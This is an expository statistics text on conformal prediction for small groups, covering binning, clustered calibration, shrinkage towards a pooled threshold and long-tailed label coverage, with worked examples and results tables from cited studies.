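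### When the stricter rank does not help

The stricter rank relies on independent scores and can lose all its benefit without them. In the earlier example of 50 scans from 10 patients, ranks 46 to 50 all come from the same patient, so moving from rank 46 to rank 49 barely changes the threshold. The chance of covering less than 90% of new patients stays at about 35%, whereas the calculation for independent scores gives 3.4%. The minimum size applies to the number of patients, and 10 are too few for a finite threshold at this standard.

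For independent groups below the minimum, the user can accept a weaker guarantee instead of an infinite threshold. The largest of 20 scores reaches 90% coverage with 88% confidence, or 86% coverage with 95% confidence. With 10 scores, the largest guarantees only 74% coverage at 95% confidence. That score is already the group's threshold, so the user only learns from the calculation how little protection it offers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees* recommends relaxing the minimum coverage or the confidence when intervals become too wide, after considering what the application can tolerate.

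The minimum size causes the most trouble when the groups are labels. In the ImageNet experiment with an average of 20 calibration examples per label, almost every label had enough examples for a finite threshold at the corrected rank. With 95% confidence for each label, a label needs 29 examples, and random sampling would leave about 97% of the 1,000 labels short. Labels without a finite threshold are included in every prediction set, so each set would list roughly 970 labels, compared with 23 under ordinary separate thresholds.

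## Binning features, predictions or outcomes

With only 10 or 20 scores in a group, any choice of rank gives a threshold that is either very noisy or very high. If the groups are ranges of a continuous quantity, such as age, trip length or predicted price, the user sets the boundaries and can widen the ranges to include more calibration examples. Dividing a quantity into ranges and giving each range its own threshold is called binning. Wider bins have less noisy thresholds because they contain more scores, but they apply the same threshold to cases that are less alike.

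### How wide should a bin be?

Suppose a user divides 1,000 calibration points into bins of equal size, with a 90% target. Excess coverage and its standard deviation across calibration sets follow from the Beta law. To show the effect of mixing unlike cases, the table also assumes that scores are exponential and that their mean rises steadily from 1 to 3 along the feature, as errors might with trip length. All columns after the second are in percentage points:

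| Bins | Points per bin | Expected excess coverage | Standard deviation | Error from mixing cases | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 8.3 |

The mixing error is the root-mean-square difference between the target and the coverage at individual feature values, when each bin's threshold hits the target exactly on average over the bin. With a single bin, coverage ranges from 99% for the shortest trips to 79% for the longest. With five bins, coverage in the most uneven bin ranges only from 94% to 86%. The last column adds the calibration noise.

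Five bins do best in this example. Twenty bins remove most of the remaining mixing error but double the noise, and 100 bins are worse than no binning. The mixing error is inversely proportional to the number of bins, and the variance of the noise is proportional to it. The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of the calibration set's size, so doubling the best number of bins requires eight times as much data.

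Narrow bins also widen intervals by increasing the threshold bias, which for exponential scores is 27% with 10 points per bin and 1.2% with 200. If the user fixes the boundaries in advance and the bins fill unevenly, about a third of the 100 bins would have too few points for a finite threshold.

Requiring equal coverage across groups can lengthen intervals even when every threshold is exact. *Approximation to Object Conditional Validity with Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Bellotti, 2021) gives an example. A feature X is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the outcome is uniform between 0 and X. The shortest intervals with 90% coverage overall are [0, 1] when X is 1 and [0, 1.6] when X is 2. They cover 100% and 80% of outcomes, respectively, and their average length is 1.3. Covering 90% of outcomes for each value of X requires intervals such as [0, 0.9] and [0, 1.8], which have an average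 length of 1.35.

### Bins on features

The simplest bins are ranges of one feature. The crepes documentation shows how to divide a feature into bins with equal numbers of points, using ten bins by default. With 1,000 calibration points, each bin gets 100.

*pintervals* tests binning by region on predictions of US counties' voter turnout in the 2016 presidential election, using 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. With a pooled threshold and a 90% target, the intervals covered 94.9% of counties in the Midwest but only 84.7% in the West. With a separate threshold for each of four regions, coverage was between 89.0% and 89.8% in every region. These regions are large, so the test gives little evidence about narrow bins.

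Binning on several features at once can leave too few calibration points in each bin. Five ranges for each of four features make 625 cells, so 1,000 calibration points average only 1.6 per cell. Bellotti raises this problem and notes that the guarantee applies only to the categories the user chose. For example, a house-price model's intervals might cover 90% of sales across the United Kingdom but only 75% in Devon, and binning on floor area would not necessarily correct that.

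### Bins on predicted difficulty

One way to avoid a grid of cells is to summarise all the features in one number, an estimate of how hard each case is to predict. This might be the model's average error on similar cases, or the disagreement among the trees of a random forest. The usual method divides each error by this estimate, σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q·σ(x). Boström and Johansson (2020), in *Mondrian conformal regressors*, identify two problems with these normalised intervals. An interval can be several times larger than the largest error in the calibration data, because its width grows in proportion to σ(x), with no upper limit. And when σ(x) predicts the true errors poorly, the intervals should be about the same size, but in the paper's experiments the sizes varied more than with a good estimate.

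Boström and Johansson propose binning the difficulty estimates instead. They sort calibration cases by σ(x), divide them into bins and compute an ordinary threshold in each bin. The estimate then determines only a case's bin. Half the interval's width is an error the model made on a calibration case, so the interval can't be longer than twice the largest observed error, provided the bin is big enough for a finite threshold. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the intervals were valid, about as narrow as normalised ones and clearly narrower than standard ones. Their sizes also varied more when the difficulty estimate was more accurate, as they should.

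Small bins weaken that last advantage. If the difficulty estimate is useless, so that every bin has the same exponential error distribution, the intervals should all be equally wide, but calibration noise alone makes their widths vary. The standard deviation is 9% of the average width with 200 calibration points per bin, 19% with 50 and 42% with 10.

Boström (2022), in *crepes*, works through an example with house prices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a 95% target. The difficulty estimate was the average error on the five nearest calibration cases, cut into 20 equal bins:

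| Method | Coverage | Mean interval size | Median interval size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 94.8% | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Normalised | 94.9% | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| 20 difficulty bins | 95.3% | 0.059 | 0.044 |

Binning shortened the typical interval by more than a quarter but left the mean length almost unchanged, because the hardest houses got much longer intervals. Normalising gave a lower mean length. Boström says that users may form the bins in almost any way that doesn't use the outcomes. But this example uses them indirectly, since the difficulty estimates come from the errors on other calibration cases. Overall coverage shows no sign of harm, though a small effect would be easy to miss in a single split.

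The model's prediction is also convenient to bin. Models often overestimate low outcomes and underestimate high ones, and an interval centred on the prediction can't correct for that. *Mondrian Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Boström, Johansson and Löfström, 2021) divides predictions into five equal bins and uses the signed errors in each bin, so that the interval can move up or down as well as change its length. On 33 datasets, the average interval size fell from 0.295 for standard conformal intervals to 0.275, about the same as the 0.279 for normalised intervals. Even the smallest dataset, with 506 cases, left about 90 calibration errors per bin, so these experiments don't test very small bins either.

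In classification, the model's confidence in its top label could serve as the difficulty estimate. However, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found that when an image classifier's top label was wrong, coverage fell as its confidence rose. A bin of confident predictions mixes these errors with the many predictions that are correct. The true label's rank in the model's predictions would separate them, but it is unknown for a new image. Kaur and colleagues therefore add a trust score, which compares an image's distance from training examples of the predicted label with its distance from examples of other labels.

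### Bins on the outcome

Some users care most about a range of the outcome itself, such as very long trips or severe conflicts. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, give each range its own threshold and so extend label-conditional coverage to numerical outcomes. The procedure is:

1. Fit the model and compute the calibration scores as usual.
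2. Divide the possible outcomes into bins.
3. Put each calibration example into the bin of its true outcome, and compute a threshold from the scores in each bin.
4. For a new case, go through the bins one at a time. In each, keep the outcomes whose score is at or below that bin's threshold.
5. Combine the outcomes kept from all the bins.

Suppose trips under 30 minutes have a threshold of 5 minutes and longer trips have one of 25 minutes. For a predicted time of 20 minutes, the lower bin contributes 15 to 25 minutes. The upper bin allows errors of up to 25 minutes but contains only times of 30 minutes or more, so it contributes 30 to 45 minutes. The prediction set combines these two intervals, with a gap between 25 and 30 minutes.

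The user can leave the gap or fill it. With the gap, coverage in each bin is close to the target, but the set is awkward to explain because it excludes 27 minutes and includes 40, which is further from the prediction. Joining the pieces gives a single interval from 15 to 45 minutes. Filling the gap can only add outcomes, so the guarantee still holds in every bin, but coverage in some bins is then above the target. *pintervals* leaves the gaps by default.

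As with labels, one bin's threshold affects every prediction. If the top bin has too few examples for a finite threshold, every interval includes that whole bin, and the intervals have no upper end if the outcome has no upper limit. Randahl and colleagues describe the threshold as the plain 1−α quantile of the bin's scores. Leaving out the rank correction hardly matters with hundreds of scores per bin, but small bins need it.

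To test the method, Randahl and colleagues simulated a skewed outcome, with many small values and a long upper tail. They fitted a regression to 5,000 cases, calibrated on 2,500 and tested on another 2,500. Coverage at a 90% target was:

| Method | Overall | Lowest quarter of outcomes | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 64% |
| Two bins | 90% | 89% | 91% | 100% | 80% |
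| Four bins, with gaps | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four bins, joined | 91% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Six bins, joined | 92% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Log-normal model | 90% | 82% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

Wide bins can hide uneven coverage. In the two-bin row, coverage averages 90% in the upper half of outcomes, but it is 100% in one of the two quarters that make up that half and 80% in the other. Even with six bins, coverage of the very highest outcomes remained far below the target because the top bin still had a long tail. With four bins, each threshold used 625 scores, so noise had almost no effect on these results.

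A good 90% interval misses the most extreme 10% of outcomes for every kind of case, so its misses are concentrated among unusually high and low outcomes. This is why the log-normal intervals tested by Randahl and colleagues also fail in the outer quarters, a result they find striking because the data came from a log-normal distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which intervals with 95% coverage at every feature value have zero coverage among the outcomes that lie outside them. Low coverage in an outcome bin therefore doesn't show that the intervals are badly calibrated for the cases a user can recognise beforehand. Equal coverage across outcome bins is an additional demand, and meeting it requires wider intervals for any case that might turn out extreme.

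Requiring coverage within each outcome bin makes sense for conflict forecasts, where the rare violent months matter most. Randahl and colleagues forecast monthly deaths by country from 2000 to 2022. There were no deaths in 86.7% of country-months, and the top 1% accounted for nearly three quarters of all deaths. Over 1,000 random splits, standard intervals covered 98% of the months without deaths and 52% of those with deaths, or 92% overall. With one bin for zero deaths and another for one or more, coverage was 90% in both. With seven bins, from zero to 149 or more deaths, coverage stayed close to 90% in each.

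The intervals became wider, especially with more bins. Coverage of peaceful months fell from 98% to 90%, so more of their intervals wrongly excluded zero deaths. The random splits also put neighbouring months from the same country into both calibration and test data, which makes the task easier than real forecasting. When Randahl and colleagues split the data by time instead, they found similar results but slightly low coverage in the tails.

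The county turnout data in *pintervals* give a second test, with four bins that roughly match the quarters of turnout. These are averages over 1,000 random splits:

| Method | Lowest turnout | Second bin | Third bin | Highest turnout | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 78.8% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 8.3 points |
| Four bins, with gaps | 89.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.4% | 1.9 points |
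| Four bins, joined | 89.5% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 2.0 points |

Each bin had roughly 390 calibration and 390 test counties. At that size, sampling noise alone would produce a coverage gap of about 1.7 points, so little systematic error remained. Joining the pieces of each interval to remove the gaps between them added only about one percentage point to overall coverage.

### Choosing the edges from the calibration data

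The proof of coverage in each bin assumes that the user fixed the bins without looking at the calibration data. Randahl and colleagues set the bin edges in their simulation at percentiles of the calibration outcomes, which technically breaks this assumption but barely affects coverage. Each edge is then the outcome of one calibration case. Given the edges, the other calibration cases in a bin and any new case that falls there are independent draws from the population within that range. The case that marks the edge is the only exception, and it can push expected coverage at most α/n_g below the target, which is 0.2 percentage points for a bin of 50 at a 90% target.

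The risk is greater when an algorithm searches for edges that make the outcomes in each bin look alike. Toccaceli (2026), in *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression*, does this for a single feature. The method sorts cases by the feature, cuts the list into bins and uses the outcomes in a bin as the predicted distribution for new cases there. It judges the cuts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the actual outcome. Predicting each case in a bin of m from the other m−1 gives a total cost of

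m/(m−1)² · Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of cases in the bin. For any given number of bins, an efficient search finds the edges with the lowest total cost.

These edges depend on the outcomes. If a case near an edge had a very different outcome, the algorithm might have put it in the neighbouring bin. Calibration cases are therefore grouped partly by how well their outcomes agree, whereas a new case is assigned to a bin by its feature alone. Its outcome will tend to fit the bin less well, so coverage can be too low. Recomputing the edges with the new case included, for every candidate outcome, would treat all cases alike and restore the guarantee, but each candidate requires a new search. Choosing the edges on separate data also solves the problem but leaves fewer cases for calibration.

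The search also needs a limit on the number of bins. The loss formula requires at least two cases per bin, but two neighbours with almost the same outcome form a bin with almost no loss, so the total loss keeps falling as bins multiply. Toccaceli therefore chooses the number by five-fold cross-validation, finding bin edges on four fifths of the data, scoring the predicted distributions on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. Toccaceli also caps the number of bins at a tenth of the number of cases, so bins average at least eight cases during cross-validation. A single bin can still have fewer than the nine cases needed for a finite interval at a 90% target.

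In an example with 1,000 simulated cases, cross-validation gave six bins of 86 to 262 cases, and coverage on 2,000 new cases was 89.1%. Coverage was too low in the smallest bin. Toccaceli attributes this to changes in the outcome distribution within the bin, but chance may also have contributed, since the coverage of a threshold calculated from 86 cases has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

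Two small real datasets suggest that the search itself lowers coverage. Toccaceli repeatedly chose edges and calibrated on a random half of each dataset, then tested on the other half:

| Dataset | Cases used | Coverage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser | 136 | 88.5% | 0.3 points |
| Head acceleration in a motorcycle crash test | 66 | 86.9% | 0.5 points |

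A valid method would average at least 90% over such splits, and these shortfalls are five and six standard errors. The intervals were 24% and 42% shorter than constant-width intervals, partly because their coverage was lower. When the method used all the data, coverage was 90.6% and 90.3%, but this left no cases for an independent test. Toccaceli calls the violation of exchangeability mild and expects it to shrink as bins grow, but the motorcycle result is a reason for caution with bins of 10 or 20 cases.

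### Rules for choosing bins

Randahl and colleagues advise users to first decide which ranges matter for their application, such as the death tolls that would trigger a humanitarian response, and place the bin edges there. Each bin must then have enough scores for a reasonably precise threshold. They warn against fixing a minimum bin size and creating as many bins as it allows, because every extra bin tends to widen the intervals. Boström and colleagues also require bins large enough for the chosen confidence level.

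At a 90% target, a bin needs 9 scores for a finite threshold, or 29 for a threshold that reaches the target with 95% confidence. The simplest remedy for a bin with too few scores is to merge it with its neighbour. The decision to merge should depend on the number of scores in the bin, not their values. Merging groups because their scores are similar is a different method and has its own risks.

No theorem gives the best number or edges for outcome bins, and Randahl and colleagues leave data-driven ways of choosing them, such as cross-validation, to future research. For bins on a single feature, Toccaceli's procedure chooses the bins automatically, but nobody has shown how much coverage it can lose in a finite sample. There is also no proof that more bins improve coverage at a given feature value, or that the cross-validated number of bins converges to a sensible value as the data grow.

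## Sharing calibration data between similar groups

Merging neighbouring bins makes sense for age or price, because a model tends to make similar errors for people of similar age. Plant species, municipalities and diagnoses have no natural order, so they have no neighbouring bins to merge. If one of these groups has only 10 calibration scores, the user can still add scores from other groups, but has to find out which groups are alike, often from very few scores.

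Sharing calibration data between groups makes a group's threshold less noisy but can bias it. If ten groups with 10 scores each share one threshold, the standard deviation of its coverage falls from 8.3 to 3.0 percentage points. But the shared threshold is wrong for any group whose scores differ from the others', and adding more scores from the other groups does not correct this. In the earlier comparison with exponential scores, a group with 10 scores did better with a shared threshold unless its mean score was at least about a third higher than the other group's.

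### Clustered conformal prediction

For classification with many labels, Ding and colleagues proposed a method that looks for labels with similar score distributions and gives each cluster of labels one threshold. At a 90% target it works as follows:

1. Divide the calibration set at random into a clustering part and a threshold part.
2. For each label with at least nine examples in the clustering part, compute the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles of its scores. These five numbers summarise the upper half of the label's score distribution.
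3. Sort the labels into M clusters with k-means, an algorithm that starts from M centres, assigns each label to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its labels, and repeats until nothing changes. In the averages, a label's weight is the square root of its number of examples, so the noisy percentiles of rare labels have less influence.
4. In the threshold part, put together the scores of all labels in a cluster and take the score at the corrected rank as the threshold for every label in it.
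5. Give the labels with fewer than nine clustering examples the pooled threshold, computed from the whole threshold part.

Labels in the last step form what Ding and colleagues call the null cluster. They have too few scores for a finite 90th percentile, so the algorithm has no sound basis for assigning them to any other cluster.

The user must choose M, the number of clusters. Ding and colleagues suggest two rules of thumb: each label should have at least twice as many clustering examples as there are clusters, and each cluster should have at least 150 scores for computing its threshold. On ImageNet, these rules gave four clusters when labels averaged 10 calibration examples each, and seven to twelve clusters when they averaged 50. Results were similar over a wide range of M.

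### The guarantee for a single label

The scores used to set a cluster's threshold are not used to form the cluster, so they are exchangeable with the score of a new case whose label belongs to it. By the usual ranking argument, coverage over the cluster as a whole is at least 1−α. Coverage for a single label may be lower, depending on how much its scores differ from those of the other labels in the cluster.

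Let F_y(s) be the share of label y's scores at or below s. Suppose that for any two labels in the cluster, these shares differ by at most ε at every value of s. (Statisticians call the largest such difference the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.) The score distribution F of the whole cluster is a weighted average of its labels' distributions, so F_y is also within ε of F at every s. This includes the threshold q, where F_y(q) is the coverage of label y and F(q) is the coverage of the cluster. Since F(q) averages at least 1−α over calibration sets,

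coverage of label y ≥ 1 − α − ε.

If all labels in a cluster have the same score distribution, ε is zero and each label gets the full guarantee. Otherwise the bound is often pessimistic, because ε is the largest difference between the distributions at any score, and the difference at the threshold may be smaller. For the earlier groups A and B, with exponential scores of mean 1 and 2, ε is 0.25. The bound is then 65% coverage at a 90% target, but the pooled threshold gives B 71.8%.

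A user can't determine ε from a small sample. Even if two labels have identical score distributions, samples of 10 scores from each will differ by an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.34 by chance. So although the theorem explains why clustering can work, it gives no usable coverage figure for a particular rare label. It gives no guarantee for labels in the null cluster.

### Results on image labels

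With an average of 20 calibration examples per ImageNet label, and one minus the predicted probability as the score, clustering gave a coverage gap of 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the pooled threshold and 5.4 for separate ones. Prediction sets held an average of 2.7 labels with clustering, 1.9 with pooling and 23 with separate thresholds. By the Beta law, separate thresholds would need between 35 and 40 examples per label to match clustering's coverage gap.

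The next table gives the coverage gap in points, followed by the average set size, for clustering on all four datasets:

| Dataset (labels) | 10 per label | 20 per label | 50 per label | 75 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000) | 4.9; 2.5 | 3.9; 2.7 | 3.1; 2.6 | 2.8; 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 4.2; 8.9 | 3.6; 8.9 | 2.9; 9.3 | 2.8; 9.1 |
| Places365 (365) | 4.5; 7.1 | 3.9; 7.1 | 3.0; 7.8 | 2.9; 7.9 |
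| iNaturalist (663) | 6.9; 3.1 | 6.4; 3.4 | 5.7; 3.7 | 5.3; 3.8 |

With 10 examples per label, clustering is hardly better than pooling. On ImageNet, the method used 89% of the calibration data to form the clusters, leaving about nine clustering examples for a typical label. Nearly half the labels would have fewer than nine by chance and receive the pooled threshold. With 75 examples per label, clustering loses its advantage over separate thresholds because a label's own scores are nearly enough to set its threshold. On iNaturalist, separate thresholds had a smaller gap at that size, 4.8 points compared with 5.3 for clustering, but their sets contained 55 labels on average, compared with 3.8 for clustering.

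Clustering also helps little when the score already makes coverage even across labels. With APS on ImageNet, the gap with pooled calibration was 2.6 points. Clustering left it at 2.6 with 20 examples per label and raised it to 3.0 with 10. Ding and colleagues recommend clustering mainly for 20 to 75 examples per label, and note that this range depends on the dataset and the score.

### House prices in 286 municipalities

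The same method works for groups that depend on features. In *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*, Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024) applied it to 84,975 home sales in Norway in 2015, with the 286 municipalities as groups. Oslo had 18,028 sales and the smallest municipalities had 10; 167 municipalities had fewer than 100. The researchers used half the sales for clustering and calibration, a quarter for fitting the model and a quarter for testing.

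With a suitable number of clusters, the coverage gap across municipalities was smaller than with either a pooled threshold or separate ones. The improvement was largest in the smallest municipalities. In the largest cities, coverage varied slightly more than with separate thresholds, since cities with thousands of sales don't need data from other municipalities. As in other studies, clustering had much less room to improve conformalized quantile regression, because its scores were already more similar across the country.

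Hjort and colleagues also tried clustering municipalities by location. This worked less well than clustering by scores, both for errors in price and for errors relative to the predicted price. The score-based clusters formed no clear pattern on the map. For relative errors, all municipalities with more than 1,000 sales ended up in one cluster, however far apart they were. Merging neighbouring municipalities would therefore have pooled calibration data from municipalities with dissimilar errors, even though it is reasonable to assume that nearby housing markets behave alike.

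The study has three weaknesses. First, a municipality with 100 sales has about 25 test sales. At that size, noise alone produces an average gap of 4.9 points even if true coverage is exactly 90%, so the measured gaps are weak evidence of how large the true gaps are. Second, the paper defines its thresholds as plain 90th percentiles without the rank correction. This puts separate thresholds at a disadvantage in small municipalities, where expected coverage with 10 scores is only 81.8%. Third, the best number of clusters, between 10 and 20, comes from the test results. The rules of thumb from the ImageNet work gave 4 clusters for these data, and a standard statistical criterion gave 2 or 3.

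A simulation in the same paper tested clustering under ideal conditions, in which 100 groups shared only ten score distributions. The gap fell steadily as the number of clusters rose to about ten, then grew as adding more clusters left fewer scores in each. Clustering beat pooled and separate thresholds even when the ten distributions overlapped heavily. Real groups rarely fall into a few sets with identical distributions, so the gains on real data should be smaller.

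### Shrinking a threshold towards the pooled one

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two groups belong together. Shrinkage avoids it by moving every group's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one, and further for smaller groups. In their survey study, Rafe and Das used

shrunk threshold = w_g · q_g + (1 − w_g) · q, with w_g = n_g/(n_g + 50),

where q_g is the group's own threshold and q the pooled one. A group of 50 gets the midpoint. In the survey, the weight on a group's own threshold ranged from 0.39 for the smallest group, with 32 calibration respondents, to 0.88 for the largest, with 355.

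The idea goes back to a result of James and Stein from 1961, which showed that pulling several noisy estimates towards a common value can lower their total squared error. To see where the weight comes from, suppose the variance of q_g is σ²/n_g and the group's true quantile differs from the pooled one by b. If the pooled threshold has negligible noise, the squared error of the mixture averages

w² · σ²/n_g + (1 − w)² · b²,

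and the weight that minimises it is n_g/(n_g + λ) with λ = σ²/b². So λ is the group size at which noise and bias matter equally. Groups that differ a lot from the rest need a small λ, and groups that hardly differ need a large one. Rafe and Das set λ to 50 for all groups, to match the scale of their smallest ones. For exponential scores, that is the right value when a group's true quantile differs from the pooled one by about 18%.

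The results for their boosted trees, averaged over 100 splits at a 90% target, were:

| Measure | Pooled | Shrunk | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of Black college graduates | 86.7% | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Lowest group average | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Highest group average | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Average distance of group averages from 90% | 1.4 points | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Average set size, out of 5 answers | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.28 |

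Shrinkage removes most of the shortfall for Black college graduates and adds only 0.16 answers to their average set, compared with 0.44 for a separate threshold. Rafe and Das view shrinkage less favorably because it barely changed the gap between the best and worst group within each split, but most of that gap is noise.

### When shrinkage fails

The survey groups differed little from one another: even under pooling, the worst-served group was only 3.3 points below the target. Group B from the earlier example is a harder case. Its scores are exponential with mean 2, its true 90% quantile is 4.61, and the pooled threshold is 2.53. With 10 calibration examples, its own threshold averages 5.86 and gets a weight of 10/60, so the shrunk threshold averages

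(1/6) · 5.86 + (5/6) · 2.53 ≈ 3.08.

A threshold of 3.08 covers only 79% of group B. Larger groups do better, but slowly:

| Calibration examples in B | Weight on own threshold | Average shrunk threshold | Expected coverage, separate | Expected coverage, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 90.9% | 78.2% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 3.29 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 3.68 | 90.2% | 83.7% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 3.99 | 90.1% | 86.1% |

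With 10 examples, coverage is below 90% in more than 99% of calibration sets, compared with 35% for a separate threshold.

Shrinkage does, however, reduce the root-mean-square error of the threshold, which is the reason for using it. For group B, this error is 2.79 score units for the separate threshold, 2.08 for the pooled one and 1.58 for the shrunk one. The separate threshold has the largest error because it is sometimes far too high, but this adds only a few points of coverage, while a threshold that is too low by the same amount loses many more. A weight chosen to minimise squared error in the threshold therefore tends to leave coverage too low. Even the weight that minimises this error for group B, about 0.40, gives expected coverage of only 84%.

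If B's scores had the same distribution as everyone else's, the same formula would work very well. Expected coverage would be 90.8%, and its standard deviation would fall from 8.3 to 1.7 points.

Shrinkage also removes the group's coverage guarantee. The ranking argument holds only if the threshold is one of the group's own scores at a fixed rank, which a mixture of two thresholds is not. Rafe and Das acknowledge this and present the method as a practical comparison. In their study, overall coverage stayed close to the target on average, but that is little evidence about coverage in a small group.

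### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model treats the groups as draws from a wider population of groups. A Bayesian version would estimate from the data how much the groups differ and use that estimate to set the amount of shrinkage, whereas Rafe and Das fixed λ at 50. With 12 groups, the estimate would be rough, and the reliability of the intervals would depend on how accurate the assumed shape of the distributions is.

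Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, keep the two layers but don't assume the distributions have a particular shape. Their groups are patients in a medical database, each with several measurements. One of their methods picks a single score at random from each group. If the groups are independent draws from one population, these scores are exchangeable with a score from a new group, so the ranking argument applies with the number of groups as the sample size. At a 90% target, this method needs at least nine groups. Another method averages the groups' score distributions with equal weight and takes a quantile of the average. It uses all the data, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many groups.

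This approach can give a finite threshold to a group with no calibration data, which is impossible when each group is calibrated separately. However, the coverage is an average over groups. A new hospital drawn at random from the population gets 90% coverage in expectation, but a particular hospital with unusual patients may get much less. Shrinkage is instead meant to improve the threshold for a specific, known group.

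### Interpolation for long-tailed labels

The hardest cases are collections with a long tail, in which a few labels have thousands of examples and most have almost none. For these, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* by Ding and colleagues tests a simple form of shrinkage that uses the same weight τ for every label:

threshold for label y = τ · q_y + (1 − τ) · q.

If a label has too few examples for a finite threshold, the method first replaces the infinite threshold with 1, the largest possible score. Setting τ = 0 gives the pooled threshold, and τ = 1 gives the separate one.

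Lowering the weight τ from 1 to slightly below 1 makes prediction sets much smaller. Suppose the pooled threshold is 0.95 and τ is 0.99. A rare species with an infinite threshold then gets a threshold of 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.95 = 0.9995, so it enters the prediction set only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.0005. For a typical photograph, most of a thousand species fall below even that probability. On the 1,081 plant species, lowering the weight to just below 1 reduced the average set from 780 species to fewer than 8.

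The interpolated threshold guarantees overall coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% at a 90% target. It always lies between the pooled threshold and the label's separate threshold, so a miss occurs only if the new score exceeds at least one of them. The score exceeds each with probability at most α, so it exceeds at least one with probability at most 2α. This argument holds for any weights between 0 and 1, including those of Rafe and Das, but it gives no useful bound on coverage for a single rare label.

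An artificial example comes close to this limit. In it, 90% of cases have label A and 10% have label B. A's score is 0 in 90% of its cases and 0.5 in the rest, and B's score is always 1. The pooled threshold is 0.5, which covers all of A and none of B, or 90% overall. Separate thresholds of 0 for A and 1 for B cover 90% of A and all of B, or 91% overall. Any mixture of the pooled and separate thresholds is below 0.5 for A and below 1 for B, so it covers 90% of A and none of B, or 81% overall. On the real image data, Ding and colleagues found overall coverage at or above 90%.

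A more elaborate version borrows scores from every other label, with more weight on labels that seem similar. Judging similarity by how common the labels were in the training data worked better than comparing estimates of each label's 90% quantile from its calibration scores, probably because those estimates were so noisy that labels looked similar by chance. Neither version did better than plain interpolation.

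### A score that allows for rarity

Instead of changing the thresholds, the user can change the score and keep one pooled threshold. To make up for the low probabilities that classifiers give rare labels, Ding and colleagues divide each probability by the label's frequency in the training data. Their prevalence-adjusted score is

s(x, y) = − p̂(y|x) / p̂(y),

where p̂(y|x) is the model's probability for label y and p̂(y) is the label's frequency. A species that makes up one in 10,000 training pictures and gets a probability of 1% has a ratio of 100. A species that makes up 5% of pictures and gets a probability of 50% has a ratio of only 10. The rare species therefore enters the set first.

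This score is designed for macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the labels' coverages, whereas marginal coverage weights each label by its frequency. Adding label y to the prediction set for pictures of a certain kind increases the average set size in proportion to how common such pictures are overall. It increases macro-coverage in proportion to how common they are among pictures of y. By Bayes' rule, the increase in macro-coverage divided by the increase in set size is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so adding the labels with the highest ratios first gives the most macro-coverage for a given average set size. This argument assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice the model estimates them, and its estimates are least reliable for rare labels.

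Because the method still uses an ordinary pooled threshold, it keeps the full guarantee of 1 − α marginal coverage. On the 1,081 plant species at a 90% target, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Marginal coverage | Macro-coverage | Species with coverage of 50% or less | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.7% | 52.5% | 39% | 1.57 |
| Clustered | 88.2% | 51.3% | 40% | 1.57 |
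| Interpolated, weight 0.9 | 90.1% | 67.1% | 25% | 2.24 |
| Pooled, prevalence-adjusted score | 90.2% | 75.5% | 17% | 2.57 |
| Interpolated, weight just below 1 | 90.8% | 85.6% | 10% | 7.58 |
| Separate | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% | 780 |

The adjusted score makes the average list one species longer and cuts the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180. These counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than 10 test pictures, and measured coverage for a species with one test picture can only be 0% or 100%.

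Clustering did no better than pooling here. Most species are too rare to cluster, so they go into a null cluster that uses the pooled threshold. The null cluster probably also explains why clustering's marginal coverage fell below the target. Under pooling, common species get more than 90% coverage, which offsets the lower coverage of rare species. Clustering brings the common species down to about 90% and leaves the rare ones unchanged, so the average drops. The guarantee for clusters does not rule this out, since it excludes the null cluster.

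*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) changes the score in a different way, by penalising common labels that rank low among the model's guesses and leaving rare labels unpenalised. The pooled threshold then adjusts to keep marginal coverage at the target, which shifts coverage from common labels to rare ones. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, this halved the coverage difference between common and rare labels, each taken as a whole, from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points. It also made the prediction sets slightly smaller.

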